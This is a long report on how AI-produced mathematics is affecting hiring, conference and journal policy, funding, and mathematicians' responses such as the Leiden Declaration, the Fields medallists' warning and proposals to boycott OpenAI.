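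The number of papers was a weak measure of a mathematician's work even before AI. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) repeats a saying his co-blogger heard, "Deans can't read but they can count." In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, describes a frantic race to publish, with ever larger prizes for a few people. She calls AI the profession's doping problem, which began with checking a bibliography and grew until mathematicians could leave the choice of what to calculate to the machine.

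Committees could count only good papers, but in *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic doubts that they do this and adds that good papers become harder to find as ordinary ones multiply. Committees would have to read more to maintain their current standards.

The other evidence in an application has problems too. Theoretical computer scientists list authors alphabetically, so committees have never been able to tell from the author list who did what. Authors often disclose their use of AI, but Fortnow expects them to word the disclosures carefully, or misleadingly, once hiring depends on them. Recommendation letters in his field are as positive as the writer can make them without lying, and he says many now seem to be written by AI. He also asks whether committees would be rewarding candidates for good prompting and access to the most expensive models.

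### Three works and a chalk talk

A group of theory faculty has published two hiring guidelines, which Fortnow quotes and recommends. Committees should consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They should also test how well candidates understand those works, for example with a blackboard talk or longer mathematical interviews.

The cap removes the reward for writing a fourth paper, and similar caps are common in Europe. According to Huiberts's *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, the UK's national evaluation of universities limits the number of publications, as do the main German and Dutch research funders. The European Research Council accepts up to ten. The cap is practical but far from universal. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs she applied for did.

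The July cut-off favours people who started earlier. Suppose two people apply for a job in 2029, one who had published eight papers before July 2026 and one who began a doctorate that autumn. The committee would consider eleven works by the first and three by the second. Some of this difference is justified, because work done before AI was so capable is better evidence of a person's own ability, but it puts the youngest candidates at a disadvantage.

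A department that spent an hour testing the understanding of each of 300 applicants would need seven and a half working weeks, so in practice only finalists will give chalk talks. Committees will still choose finalists from papers and letters. Fortnow suggests that AI could read the applications more thoroughly than people do and conduct a first interview about a candidate's research, but he suspects departments would feel queasy about this. When he chaired a department, he asked applicants to upload a single paper, and he is not sure that someone read every one.

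A candidate could also pass a chalk talk by studying a machine's proof until they understood it. That would be a serious flaw if committees wanted to know who found the proof, but the talk would still test the right skills if universities mainly need people who understand mathematics and can teach it.

Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring committees to rely on the kinds of sustained interaction they propose for graduate education, and not on papers alone. Such interaction is harder to fake, but it gives more weight to confidence and to personal contact with the people hiring. David Bessis valued the old system partly because counting theorems left less room for favouritism. Departments could limit favouritism by asking every finalist the same kinds of question and recording the answers.

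In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (September 2026), Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell University, asks committees to change what they reward without waiting for everyone else. Harlev wants job advertisements in the current hiring season to name the activities that a department expects to remain valuable, and committees to give those activities a lot of weight, so that students can prepare for something definite. Calegari's preferred activity is returning to fields that others consider finished. He argues that mathematicians should put their effort into hiring, publishing and training, because they have far more control over these than over trillion-dollar companies.

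### Credit for explaining

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities reward the "motivated explanation", which explains how anyone would think of an idea. He wants a new and compelling one to earn the kind of credit that solving an open problem has earned in the past. Such explanations are distinct from popularisation, and readers may need deep expertise to follow them.

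A motivated explanation differs from a proof mainly in its order. A proof usually begins with definitions, whereas a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has met the problem it solves. For example, a textbook proof of Galois's results on equations can start by defining a group. A motivated explanation could start with the roots of an equation, show that some ways of swapping them leave every known relation between them true, and introduce the word "group" when the reader needs a name for the collection of swaps.

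A motivated explanation may also begin with an idea that is slightly wrong, show where it fails and repair it. It explains why the theorem is true, why it was the right one to state and how other mathematicians use it. Terence Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample does some of this by starting with the factors of a cubic and reaching the strange formula at the end.

Sanderson admits that nobody can check an explanation the way they can check a proof. "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations," he writes. He suggests that reviewers ask of each new idea whether the reader can see where it comes from. This test is less precise than a proof checker such as Lean, but more precise than asking whether a paper is clear. Two reviewers could compare their answers idea by idea.

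His best evidence that the profession undervalues this work comes from Timothy Gowers, who edited *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which specialists introduce their fields. Gowers estimated that the book took half his working time for about five years, and said he probably would not have been offered the project without a Fields Medal. Few people without a permanent job could spend that much time on a similar project.

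Models currently hurry past the hard parts of an argument, but if they learn to explain them, a good written explanation, like a written proof, will no longer show that its author understands the argument. Sanderson's proposal would still give people a reason to produce explanations that others need, but committees would have to talk to the author as well as read the explanation.

### The STOC experiment

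The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) has gone furthest in changing its rules. It is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where conferences do much of the selecting that journals do in mathematics. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the organisers' reason, which is that people can now use AI to make progress on important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them, and so could not answer questions when presenting the work.

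Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions to the 2027 meeting. Authors must be human, give their names and agree to have the paper posted publicly, which the organisers hope will discourage unfinished drafts. Each submission needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Authors, reviewers and committee members may use AI, but the organisers expect them to disclose how. Because the papers are public, reviewers can put them into a language model without breaking confidentiality.

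The last two STOC meetings each received about 800 submissions, and the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027. By early November the public list had 1,665, more than double the usual number.

| Conference | Field | Growth in submissions for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | Algorithms | 50% |
| ITCS | Theoretical computer science | 66% |
| STOC | Theoretical computer science | About 108% |
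| ICLR | Machine learning | About 200% |

STOC's rules did not keep submissions down, but nobody can know how many there would have been without them. The deadline was 2 November, less than four weeks after OpenAI's October release showed what AI could do. The limit of five affects only people who would have submitted six or more, so it would not stop a large number of newcomers from submitting one paper each. The number under review has probably fallen since, because the organisers treat papers without a video uploaded by 16 November as withdrawn.

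The committee has 99 members. If three people read each of 1,665 papers, that comes to about 50 papers per member, compared with about 24 for 800 papers. Outside reviewers will do much of this reading. The videos would last 555 to 833 hours in total, so if the committee split them evenly, each member would watch six to eight hours. That is much less time than reading the papers would take, which may be the main practical advantage of the requirement.

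How much the video should count is less clear. The organisers say they still mainly evaluate the paper, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) raises the concern that judging videos will hurt non-native English speakers and strengthen unconscious bias. Fortnow, who wrote the post, supports naming authors but notes that the limit of five may hurt students whose supervisor works with many people, because a student cannot submit a joint paper once the supervisor has used all five places.

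He also expects some authors to hold back preliminary results, since anyone can now read and extend them. This risk is greater than it used to be, as OpenAI showed when it finished a problem within days of hearing a rumour. The rules may therefore discourage unfinished work for a reason the organisers did not intend. The organisers describe the policies as experiments and plan to keep what works.

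*A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, August 2026) proposes that conferences sort papers into separate tracks instead of limiting them, because work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences. Feige also thinks AI can make reviewing faster and better.

### Journals and arXiv

Most mathematicians post new papers on arXiv, a public preprint server, before sending them to a journal. In January 2023 arXiv told authors that they could not list an AI tool as an author, should report significant use of one, and were each responsible for the whole paper. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, because it was receiving so many written by AI. That restriction did not cover mathematics or ordinary research papers.

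Journals took a similar line. Springer Nature, which publishes the leading journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*, announced in January 2023 that it would not accept language models as authors and that researchers should document their use of them. It has also asked referees not to upload manuscripts to AI tools, partly for confidentiality. STOC avoids the confidentiality problem by making everything public, but few journals could do this without changing how they work.

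The rules on authorship date from early 2023, when language models could barely do school mathematics. They cover who is responsible for a paper but not how much an AI-written theorem is worth. They also do not apply to companies that publish elsewhere. Anthropic named Claude as the author of its August paper on the zeta function, and arXiv's rule would forbid that. OpenAI put its October manuscripts on GitHub.

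Baker, who serves on several editorial boards, has said that journals are leaning towards judging the mathematics in a paper regardless of how much of it AI produced. This is simple and spares editors an investigation they could not carry out. But it leaves hiring committees, which have relied on journals to identify good mathematicians, to work out what the author contributed. Journals could help with little effort by printing a short account of who did what, although Fortnow's worry about carefully worded disclosures applies to these accounts too.

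In November Avigad told an audience that AI-generated content was overwhelming arXiv and the journals. Referees are mostly unpaid, so a journal that receives twice as many papers cannot simply hire more referees. Even if Lean did most of the error-checking, referees would still have to judge readability, which is the main weakness of machine-written papers. Editors may have to reject more papers without sending them to a referee. That would favor mathematicians whose names they know, at a time when outsiders are finding it easier to prove theorems.

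### Jobs and funding

In Avigad's account, universities employ mathematicians mainly because students take their courses. Some students enjoy mathematics enough to major in it, and many more take it because engineering, business and computer science departments require it. AI threatens both kinds of enrollment. Students may enjoy the subject less if doing it means querying a machine, and AI can do the homework that mathematicians have set for decades. Avigad warns that if mathematics departments do not teach engineers to use AI, engineering departments will no longer need their courses. On this view, AI that does calculus homework threatens mathematicians' jobs more than AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis.

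Etingof and Gerovitch are more hopeful. They expect teaching posts to change slowly, because universities still teach in person even though students have had excellent online lectures for years. Donors have also endowed some positions specifically for mathematics, and universities generally cannot spend that money on anything else. They add that people with doctorates in mathematics have always found good work outside universities. This is their weakest reason, because those employers are adopting AI too.

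Endowments also favour universities that are already rich. Fortnow's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that jobs in the neighbouring field of theoretical computer science are mostly at universities with large endowments and at the main state universities, while many others have cut or frozen hiring. He expects the strongest students to find good positions and the next group to struggle. A candidate may even find it easier to get a job at a top university than at a middling one. He advises applicants to discuss AI in both their research and teaching statements, because departments need people to teach new AI degrees.

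Fortnow blames several causes, including falling student numbers, visa policy and the poor job market for computer science graduates. AI contributes to some of these, but mathematicians would face a difficult market even without it.

Federal funding is also uncertain. A White House report has used AI's success in mathematics as a case study to argue for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions, mainly universities. Aougab tells students that the Trump administration intends to move still more money from universities to private AI development. The National Science Foundation pays for much American research in pure mathematics. Fortnow thinks Congress, which sets the foundation's budget, could restore its funding, though this might take years.

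The October release gives some support to the report's argument. OpenAI's model produced more solutions to open problems in one release than any mathematics department, and the computing probably cost a few million dollars. But the model worked on problems that mathematicians had posed and used methods that they had published. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed their approach to fluids at a public research institute in Madrid, years before any company was interested. Volunteers and academics wrote the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that made Levent Alpöge's proof easy to check. If a government stopped paying for such work, it might not notice the loss for a decade.

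### Will there be too few mathematicians?

Po-Shen Loh of Carnegie Mellon University argues in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026) that AI will create more jobs than there are people to fill them, in mathematics and every other industry. He starts from the principle that humans should help humanity flourish. He thinks human leadership is essential because no intelligent species has ever let a much less capable one decide its future, so people cannot count on a far more capable AI to leave them in control. If an industry commits to his principle, he concludes, its need for people will grow as AI advances, until the shortage of people forces AI to slow down.

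The October release shows how much human work a burst of AI research creates. At one month per manuscript, reading it would take sixty years of specialists' time. At a salary of $150,000 a year, that would cost about $9 million. The computing would have cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. So Loh is right that AI can produce work faster than people can absorb it.

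But nobody created sixty jobs. OpenAI promised better writing and some money for workshops, and specialists have been reading the manuscripts in their own time. Submissions to STOC doubled, and this created no salaried reviewing posts. Such work will become jobs only if somebody pays for it, and Loh's principle leaves open who should.

Machines can also do some of the supervising. Lean and other programs checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day, a job that would have taken people years. If models also learn to write good explanations, each result will need fewer human hours, and Loh's shortage will appear only if the number of results grows faster than the hours per result fall.

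The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a shortage of readers would slow AI only if companies had to wait for them, and OpenAI published 722 manuscripts without waiting. Loh says the outcome depends on an industry adopting his principle, so his argument reads more as a proposal than a forecast. Sahai reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that people need to understand dangerous technology. His argument could attract funding more easily, because a government can refuse to license a power plant until qualified people have examined it.

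Daniel Litt told the August meeting at OpenAI that, in the worst case, AI would produce so much research that there would be little incentive to keep human experts. The Washington Post reported that he considers this unlikely but thinks mathematicians urgently need to adapt. STOC's video rule is a small attempt to adapt, since it requires at least one person to understand each paper. The conference does not pay that person, so a university or another employer still has to.

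## What are mathematicians asking AI companies and one another to do?

Mathematicians cannot stop AI companies from running their models on open problems, but between June and October 2026, groups of mathematicians proposed asking the companies to behave differently, refusing to help them, and changing how mathematicians run their own institutions.

### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, in the Netherlands, to discuss how computers were affecting mathematical research. They disagreed about a lot. The workshop's organisers, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, recall in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that some participants looked forward to handing the tedious parts of proof writing to computers, while others thought those parts might contain something essential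 to the craft.

Participants nevertheless decided to write a joint statement, modelled on similar documents about open science and data management. The statement is 11 pages long, and Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden University, told Scientific American that no other text so short had involved so much debate. Sixteen researchers from 15 universities published it on 2 June 2026, according to Leiden University (2026).

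OpenAI had announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture two weeks earlier. Michael Harris, one of the 16, objected to how the press then told the story. He wrote in Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* that the group had been discussing the date for more than a month, and that none of them knew OpenAI's result was coming.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* starts from five values. A proof should give the highest degree of certainty and explain why its conclusion is true. Each result should have named authors who take credit and answer for mistakes. Anyone should in principle be able to check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. They should choose the direction of their own research, because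 making those choices is how a community acquires understanding and judgement.

The 16 researchers argue that AI threatens all five values, and often harms students and early-career mathematicians most. Models can produce wrong arguments that look like proofs. Formalisation does not remove this problem, because the formal statement can still be wrong. Models trained on published papers often fail to cite the people whose work they combine. Many developers also built their training data by violating copyright or by exploiting licences written without AI in mind. Harris (2026) adds in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that company publicity, which the media repeat uncritically, distorts the public's idea of what mathematics is for.

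The recommendations are for individuals, institutions, governments and industry. The Lorentz Center says individual mathematicians should remain responsible for the correctness, originality and interpretation of their work, and should clearly disclose their use of AI. The workshop's organisers want departments to review their courses with students' help and to put more weight on posing problems, communicating ideas and criticising arguments. They also want professional societies to maintain a statement of ethical principles and revise it as the technology changes.

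The declaration had 2,616 signatures by 19 June, and the International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medals, had endorsed it. This is broad support, but signing takes little effort. The declaration leaves mathematicians free to decide whether to use AI at all.

Commelin and colleagues compare the kind of statement they want with one from the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. The biologists were mostly making rules for their own laboratories, whereas the experiments that worry mathematicians take place inside companies, which did not sign anything in Leiden.

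### The Fields medallists' warning

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published their own declaration, and Tao invited others to sign it. The medallists had discussed it for only a week. They thought the matter too urgent for wider consultation, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026) ("25 Fields medallists jointly warn of a 'severe misalignment' between AI and mathematics").

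The medallists accept that language models can now solve important open problems, but object to companies using such problems as benchmarks. Mathematicians solve problems to reach understanding, and treat solutions as a rough measure of it. Once a company optimises directly for solutions, a rising number of them is no longer evidence that anyone understands more. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

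They also complain that some companies announce solutions in a hurry, which leaves no time to write them up properly, extract the new ideas and cite earlier work. And they worry about students, because a supervisor who gives a student a problem usually cares less about the answer than about the abilities the student develops by looking for it.

Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* describes the declaration as a sign of many mathematicians' growing alarm. The medallists' argument holds as long as people are needed to develop new ideas into tools that others can use, a process that has sometimes taken centuries. It will be less persuasive to someone who expects AI to do that work too.

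### What OpenAI's advisers asked for

On 21 September OpenAI reported that its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI also announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it was consulting an independent group of that name, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group's members include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten.

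OpenAI gave no details of the solutions at first, so a doctoral student could be spending months on a problem the company had already solved, with no way to find out. The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, first asks AI companies "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". Its other recommendations are for companies that continue this testing.

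If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants that person to follow the usual route of a preprint, a journal and talks. If nobody understands it, the company takes on several duties:

- It should search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced an idea, even if the model found the idea independently.
- It should have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.
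- It should deposit the papers in a repository that no AI company controls, where each version has a permanent identifier.
- It should publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result.
- It should formalise the proofs as far as possible, and say clearly which ones are still unchecked.
- It should explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.
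- It should help to pay for the work of understanding the results, through existing nonprofit bodies that decide where the money goes.

The group also wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, which partly conflicts with the medallists' complaint about haste. The group answers that language models make it easy to improve a first draft, so a company has no excuse for leaving all the tidying up to mathematicians.

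### Should mathematicians stop working with OpenAI?

OpenAI published its 372 results a week later and said that it had drawn on the group's advice. The Association for Human Mathematics, a membership organisation, replied the next day with its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). The association accuses OpenAI of ignoring the central point of the group's advice while using the group for legitimacy. It denies that the release advanced mathematics, calling it "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao reposted the statement on his blog as a guest post.

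The group had asked for prompt release as well as an end to the testing, and OpenAI followed only the first part of this advice. In its October announcement, OpenAI defended testing internal models on mathematics, saying that this helps it develop better tools for scientists. On 26 October it announced three more discoveries. A model had found the main mathematical proof among them on 18 October, nearly three weeks after the group's request.

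The best argument for a boycott is that mathematicians have something the companies need. Nine of them checked the unit distance proof for OpenAI and wrote a better version of it, and Gowers's praise was more valuable to OpenAI than anything it could have written about itself. Advisers make a release look responsible, and specialists turn unreadable manuscripts into usable mathematics, mostly without pay. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Tasmin, who studies connections in random networks (percolation theory), wrote that what stood out most about OpenAI's ten August results was their low cost. Mathematicians cannot make the computing expensive, and if money is no obstacle to a company, their cooperation is one of the few things they can withhold. They have also tried polite requests, and OpenAI did not grant the one its advisers put first.

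There are good practical objections to a boycott. With Lean, companies depend less on experts to establish that a proof is correct. If specialists refuse to read the October manuscripts, the ideas in them will go unnoticed, which hurts mathematics more than it hurts OpenAI. The association also named only OpenAI. Six weeks later an Anthropic mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, so boycotting OpenAI alone might help its rival.

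Aaronson rejects the broader position that nobody should use AI to solve open problems and "spoil our fun". He finds it untenable because it serves mathematicians' careers without any argument that the public would benefit. He says anyone may solve an open problem, even a hated corporation. He also thinks a ban would be unenforceable, because anyone with a GPT or Claude subscription will soon have the same abilities.

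The point about enforcement is a strong objection to the advisory group's request. The medical resident who solved Crouzeix's conjecture used ChatGPT, and no agreement with OpenAI about its internal models would have prevented that. But the point doesn't apply to the association's call, since mathematicians can refuse to work with a company without any enforcement. The point about the public interest applies to people who only want to protect their favourite problems. The Fields medallists gave a broader reason, which Aaronson would have to answer separately. He still wants mathematicians to keep pressing the companies, above all to prevent a catastrophe from AI.

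A narrower refusal might work better than a boycott. Mathematicians could decline to check, advise on or praise a company's result until the company had met the conditions on the advisory group's list. They would keep their leverage and could still read the papers.

### Plans that do not depend on the companies

In his plan for "Math 2.0", Tao asks mathematicians to use AI for different purposes, so that it sustains their community and the understanding behind practical applications. He uses AI himself, and says it maintains a "living summary" of his views on the technology, which includes his 9 October lecture.

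The Leiden workshop's organisers have the most concrete plan for independence from AI companies. They want academics to build their own AI tools for mathematics, with open code, transparent decisions and community oversight, so that no single company becomes indispensable. They also want benchmarks that mathematicians own. A benchmark of open-ended problems, for example, would make it harder for a company to base large claims on a narrow set of tasks.

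The obvious difficulty is money. The system built on the downloadable Kimi K3 failed First Proof's October round, and few universities could afford to train a better model. The organisers' cheaper suggestion is to license formal libraries so that companies cannot use them without attribution. Companies need these libraries, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. But Mathlib already has a permissive licence, so a stricter one would cover only later additions.

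The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences released a report at the end of October. Its announcement, quoted in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026), lists priorities including skills, independent verification, access to AI, research assessment and publication. The academy expects people to remain essential for choosing questions, supplying key ideas and judging whether AI's results are reliable. Jacob Tsimerman would dispute much of that, but independent verification and wider access would still be useful if he is right.

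### What the companies have done so far

| Request | Done | Not done |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing hard problems on unreleased models | Nothing | OpenAI has continued |
| Report failed attempts | OpenAI gave a total of about 4,000 problems | Where the failed attempts went wrong |
| Cite earlier work and write readable papers | OpenAI promised to improve both | Many October manuscripts remain hard to read |
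| Publish prompts and reasoning | OpenAI did so for 10 results | The other 362 |
| Formalise the proofs | OpenAI had Lean proofs for about 156 problems by 10 October | About 216 problems at that date |
| Use an independent repository | OpenAI set rules for revisions and citations on GitHub | OpenAI still ran the repository |
| Widen access to models | OpenAI offered free access to 200,000 researchers | Equal access to internal models |
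| Support human understanding | OpenAI promised workshops and recruited outside organisers | Independent control of the money |

OpenAI's disclosure of failures is useful but crude. The advisory group asked how many problems of comparable difficulty the model had failed to solve, so that specialists could see what is still out of reach. OpenAI gave a single total for 4,000 problems of every kind, which does not show that. Commelin and colleagues also want developers to disclose their computing and training data, but OpenAI gave only an average for the computing.

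The October manuscripts fell furthest short in their citations and exposition. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can give better approximations than those already known. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She told him that the paper was impossible to read without help from AI, and that its citations were often irrelevant and confusing. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra to assemble one basic claim from pieces scattered through the text. She also found a completely new construction in the paper, and thought there was a lot to learn "from the aliens".

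Companies have done better on formal checking, probably because a Lean certificate also helps convince people that a result is real. But a certificate does not meet every request. The advisory group wants each formal proof to come with a separate file stating the theorem, as in Palomar's template. Kevin Buzzard's count shows that some of the October Lean files do not state the paper's main theorem. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis met the request for formalisation but came without a readable paper.

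OpenAI has changed its approach several times. According to Monash Lens, it published a statement in August on its "responsibility to the mathematical community", which acknowledged concerns about attribution and about who answers for mistakes. It had advisers by September. Its 26 October announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, goes further and describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data". The manuscripts covered a conjecture about how sharply waves can focus, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a standard assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve) and a result on the theory of the forces inside atomic nuclei.

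This time OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results. The experts recommended a different way of releasing each one. This comes closer to the advisory group's principle that mathematicians, not AI companies, should lead the work of understanding, although OpenAI still chose whom to ask. The company found experts willing to help within three weeks of the association's statement, which suggests that the boycott had limited effect. OpenAI attributes the changes to feedback from academics, but it is hard to tell how much came from its advisers and how much from its critics.

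OpenAI first promised free use of its frontier models to 100,000 researchers at selected institutions, in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. On 16 November it doubled the number and opened the programme to researchers worldwide, according to its *Science* page. Free access helps students who were paying $200 a month, but it also makes more mathematicians dependent on one company, which the Leiden workshop's organisers hoped to avoid. It does not resolve the advisory group's main complaint, because a researcher with a free subscription can still spend a year on a problem that a company's internal model solves first.
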